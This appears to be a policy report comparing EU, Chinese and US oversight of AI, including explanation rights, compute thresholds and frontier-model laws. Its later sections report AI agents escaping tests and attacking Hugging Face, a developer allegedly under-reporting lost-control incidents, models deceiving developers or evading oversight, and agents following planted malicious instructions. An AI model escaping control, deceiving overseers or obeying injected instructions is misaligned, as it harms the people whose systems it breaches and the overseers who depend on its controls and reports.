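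Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has one month to answer. China's Personal Information Protection Law sets no deadline for its right to an explanation, but that right is broader in that it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this difference in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

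The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, and the company cited trade secrets.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

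A bank could tell a rejected borrower that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been 5,000 euros lower. China's central bank includes such counterfactuals among its tests, but its standard does not require banks to tell applicants the results.

The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be accurate, which the four-part test from Shanghai does not separately require. A company could not give a plausible reason that had little to do with the score. A regulator would still have to find out whether the reason was true, and the company could pick the most convenient of several counterfactuals.

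The Court held that the company cannot withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret, and that Austria could not keep a rule that normally excluded access in such cases. However, the person does not automatically get to see the secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see. The Beijing Internet Court also refused to accept secrecy as a complete answer in Tang's case, but Chinese law has no equivalent general ruling that binds other courts.

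European regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit record and a high income, and the bank refused to give him specific reasons. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for similar failures over automated rejections. These fines are much smaller than Temu's, but China has no known equivalent.

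#### Article 86 and platform workers

The GDPR leaves a gap when a clerk considers the software's recommendation and makes a genuine decision of her own. Article 86 of the AI Act would partly fill it. The article covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights is entitled to an explanation from the organisation that used the system, rather than its developer, of the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it.

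It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article is outside the chapter with the postponed duties, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and the rules that define which credit and hiring systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank would probably cite the later date to refuse a request for an explanation now.

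The EU covers couriers in a separate directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions and their relative importance. China's October draft would not require platforms to disclose the relative importance, but it would require them to reply to complaints within 48 hours. European platforms have two weeks to answer a request for review.

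### What developers of general-purpose models must document

The AI Act regulates the models behind chatbots separately from the products built on them. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

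The documentation that the EU AI Act requires for general-purpose AI models covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. It must also state what the model is designed to optimise for, whereas China's Algorithm Provisions do not require companies to publish what their feeds optimise for. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation, but the public cannot.

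#### The public summary of training data

The EU's training-data summary is public, and China has no equivalent. The Chinese standard for generative AI requires detailed records of sources, but these go to assessors and officials. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the EU summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. A large newspaper could therefore find its site on the list, though a small newspaper's site might be missing.

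The summaries have been disappointing so far. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European digital policy group Open Future, criticizes the official template for accepting broad ranges for dataset sizes instead of exact figures. Some developers have published none. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing. An earlier check in Tech Policy Press found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

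#### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the level that helps define a general-purpose model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

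6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

That is just below the threshold, and training on 17 trillion tokens would put the model over it. Computing power is easy to measure early but only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

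Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

#### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific documents for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a model documentation form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

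The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer writes a general framework for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and then a safety report on each model. The report describes the model's capabilities, the tests, the safeguards and the case for releasing it. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time of release and must update it if the risks change significantly.

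The Code requires a fuller argument about safety than a Chinese score of 90% safe answers, because the developer has to justify its conclusion and is normally expected to involve outside evaluators. Neither the Code nor the Act requires developers to explain how the neural network reaches a particular answer. Like the Chinese system, the EU's depends mainly on documents and tests of behaviour.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

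Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. That access can extend to source code, which China's algorithm filing does not appear to require. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

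Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described their contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training-data summary, received questions about copyright.

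In the most serious cases, AI agents escaped from tests. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic later disclosed incidents of its own. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while still in testing. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

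By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month. The AI Office had not announced a fine against any model developer.

The Office may continue to prefer informal methods. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues share some advantages with China's private meetings with companies, but in both cases outsiders rarely learn what changed.

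### Review before release and the breadth of filing

China checks chatbots more closely before release than the European Union does, because Chinese officials test the model themselves and can delay its release. A European developer of one of the most advanced models notifies the Commission and may send it a safety report, but does not need approval to release the model. European officials may never test a chatbot built on a smaller model.

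The Chinese review is the better safeguard against faults that show up in a short test, such as defamatory answers. Its advantage is less clear for the dangers the EU lists, because the Chinese standard does not require tests for most of them. The EU's duty to notify can also apply while a company is still training a model, whereas China's Generative AI Measures do not cover models that companies never offer to the public.

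European officials may struggle to check what developers tell them. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

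China's filing duties cover thousands of companies, while the DSA's yearly assessments and audits apply to only a few dozen very large services. A European video app with 2 million users has to describe its main parameters but does not have to file its algorithm. If the company has fewer than 50 staff and a low turnover, it is also exempt from describing the parameters. A Chinese app of the same size has to submit a self-assessment report and get a filing number.

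The breadth of China's algorithm register gives the CAC an overview of the industry that European regulators lack, and could help it notice a small service that is growing fast. For people outside government, a published audit of one very large feed is probably more useful than thousands of short register entries, because it gives them something they can check.

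## United States rules and the oversight of frontier models compared

The United States has no federal law specifically for the most capable AI models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. All three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

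These laws do little for the rejected borrower from earlier sections. She would rely instead on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s that entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

### California's SB 53

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. California's legislators defined the term by the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than capability. The table follows the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

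| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Safety framework | Not required | Published, followed and reviewed every year |
| Report at release | Basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
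| Models used internally | No report | A summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | The same |
| Penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. The framework also covers outside assessments, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the risks of models that only the developer's own staff use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. To qualify, the incident must involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.

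According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Under the law, a company must follow whatever it publishes. This makes its promises enforceable, but it also means the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The 139 commitments that Chinese delivery, travel and shopping platforms made in 2026 carry no comparable penalty.

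The public can read the frameworks and release reports. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from them if they describe what they removed and why. Incident reports and summaries about internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel, and the Act exempts them from public-records requests. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the channel. From 2027, the office must send the legislature anonymised totals every year.

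The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. These employees may be the best check on a misleading report, because the Act does not have state officials test models.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. Chinese companies also cite trade secrets to avoid disclosure, but they cannot ask a court to strike down the rule itself.

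### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The original version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

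New York's requirements for frameworks and release reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its deadline for reporting incidents is stricter, at 72 hours. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* states that a large developer must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. This statement is the nearest American equivalent of China's algorithm filing, but it identifies the company and its owners rather than describing the model.

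A new office in the department will administer the Act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office and the state's attorney general can each enforce parts of it against large developers. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The office's power to write rules may matter more than the fines, because the office could specify how detailed a framework must be without waiting for the legislature.

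### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

California alleges that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). But the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

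The Act recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

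Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A lawyer could perhaps argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but would also have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. New York's law would probably have had the same gap despite its shorter deadline, because its definition, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely follows California's.

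Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Pho that it had been a mistake to replace his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more direct allegation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have violated its own framework, which is punishable under the Act. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

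California has instead gone to court under older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. He sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The company allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

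No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data or its services, and that it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring.

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. A court order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

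The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Chinese officials have more leverage over a company with a public chatbot, because they can suspend the service without suing. But a lawsuit leaves a public record of California's accusations, and OpenAI can contest them before a judge.

Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

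### Federal pre-emption and voluntary testing

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. In *The FRONTIER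 Act Explained*, a post on a policy-tracking company's blog, Restrepo (2026) thinks it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models.

Federal testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Its specialists can look for dangers that a Chinese filing test does not cover, such as help with weapons. But CAISI cannot block a release under these agreements, and a developer that has not signed one does not have to give it access before launch.

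### Do Chinese rules cover models used only inside a company?

China has no separate legal category for frontier models. The country's most capable model and a basic chatbot go through the same generative AI filing if their owners offer them to the public in mainland China.

In China, a company does not have to file a model that it uses only internally. Its ethics committee may still have to review the model, and cybersecurity law would apply if the model broke into someone else's network. Neither the ethics rules nor the filing rules are known to require regular reports to the government on dangerous internal models. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires summaries on internal use, although developers write these themselves and the public cannot read them.

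Internal models matter because they can be well ahead of anything on the market. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored markedly higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Chinese developers presumably also have unreleased models, but these would not appear in the public register.

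SB 53 counts a model as deployed when a developer lets others copy or modify it, as with open weights. China's Generative AI Measures cover services for the public, so a company that only posted a model's weights for download might not need to file.

### Voluntary commitments by Chinese developers

Some Chinese organisations have gone further than the law requires. These are the best-known commitments and disclosures from 2024 and 2025.

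| Date | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul; Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories | Publish a framework with limits for severe risks; do not develop or release a model that safeguards cannot keep within them |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, signed by 17 companies including DeepSeek | Safety teams, adversarial testing, data and infrastructure security, more transparency, safety research |
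| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI | "Yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* on its R1 model | Results on safety benchmarks, comparisons with other models, tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards |

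The Shanghai framework is the closest in content to what California requires. The laboratory tested a range of recent models and, in a companion report, published results that a Chinese filing test would mostly not reveal. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. It also could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

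DeepSeek was fairly candid in its paper. It rated R1's safety without an external filter as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported better results with one. But the paper came out eight months after the model, too late to inform a decision on release.

Nobody can fine a company for breaking these promises. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul. The domestic commitments are also vague enough that an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

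Open weights have probably enabled more outside scrutiny than any of these documents, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models, based partly on copies it had downloaded. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, so others have reason to repeat the test, and the open weights let them do so.

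### One model in three cities

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it as a public chatbot in Shenzhen, Paris and San Francisco. For the Paris column, suppose also that the company has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

| | Shenzhen | Paris | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service for the public in mainland China | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
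| Documents | Algorithm filing; generative AI filing with a security assessment, labelling rules, keywords and test questions | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, safety framework and safety report | Safety framework, release report, summaries on internal use |
| Recipient | Guangdong's internet office and the CAC | AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for confidential reports |
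| What is public | Register entries, a general outline, suitable uses and limitations | Mainly the training-data summary | Framework and release report, minus redactions |
| Tests before release | The company's, then the officials' | The company's, normally with outside evaluators | The company's, under its own framework; federal tests are voluntary |
| Incident reports | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
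| Penalty | Warning, correction order, suspension; fines under other laws | Up to 3% of turnover, here about $30 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

The company would face the hardest obstacle to release in Shenzhen and the largest fine under AI law in Paris. In San Francisco, the public would learn the most about how the company handles catastrophic risks.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for compute thresholds

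In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan (2026) published the company's data on its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier, and that many had used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

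SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company cannot stay under the compute threshold by shifting work to later stages. Anthropic's figure also includes those stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

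Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a better one with 6 × 10^25. It remains a large frontier developer because of the older model, so it must keep a framework. But the Act's duties on release reports, internal use and incidents apply only to "frontier models", and the better model does not legally count as one, so the company could release it without a report. A rich company that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the Act, even if it had the best model in the world.

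Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models whether or not the law requires it. The law matters for companies that would prefer not to publish them, but its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations now looks too high to cover those companies reliably.

More efficient training makes this worse. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, just above the EU's threshold. In the third year it would fall below that threshold. The EU is better prepared because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

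A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Many of these will be well behind the best models by then. The forecast may be too high if outsiders have overestimated the computing behind other companies' models as much as they did for Anthropic's, but a threshold can still burden companies with mediocre models while missing a dangerous one that took less computing to train.

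A training threshold also covers only part of what determines a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power while they work.

Compute still has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more of the efficient models, but also more models that trail the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition. Under SB 53, it must consider whether companies could know in advance that they were covered and whether outsiders could check.

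Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which trains models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures seem more relevant to internal models, but outsiders would need access to the company to verify them.

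China's filing requirement for public services does not depend on training compute, so it would still cover a highly capable chatbot trained with 10^24 operations. But because the requirement depends on a model's audience rather than its abilities, a harmless poetry generator offered to the public needs a filing or a registration, while a private model that can break into networks needs neither.

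### Explaining a model's internal workings

Like the Chinese and European rules, SB 53 does not require a developer to explain how its neural network produces an answer. The closest requirement is that a developer's framework must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. A developer could look for signs of this inside the network, but it could also monitor what the model does or run behavioural tests, though a model may recognise that it is being tested.

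### The case for each approach

The argument for California's approach is that officials do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims. The approach also spares small developers much of the cost.

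California's oversight so far relies more on trust than on verification. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard verification can be even when a developer cooperates. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, had unusually close access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A state inspector bound by confidentiality could review such evidence without publishing it, but SB 53 does not create that role.

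China's approach is better suited to known faults in products for the public. It also covers small developers whose models could still harm many users. Its drawbacks are delay, political control over models' answers and little public information about test results. Regulators could extend it to weapons and cyberattacks by adding test questions, but covering models used only inside a company would require a new trigger for oversight.

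The EU has the strongest legal powers over the most capable models. These powers make up for some of the faults in its threshold, but only if the AI Office has enough specialists to use them.

California's requirement that developers report on internal use is probably the most useful starting point for dealing with models that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. It would be much stronger if it also covered capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and if developers had to report a serious loss of control even if no one was hurt.
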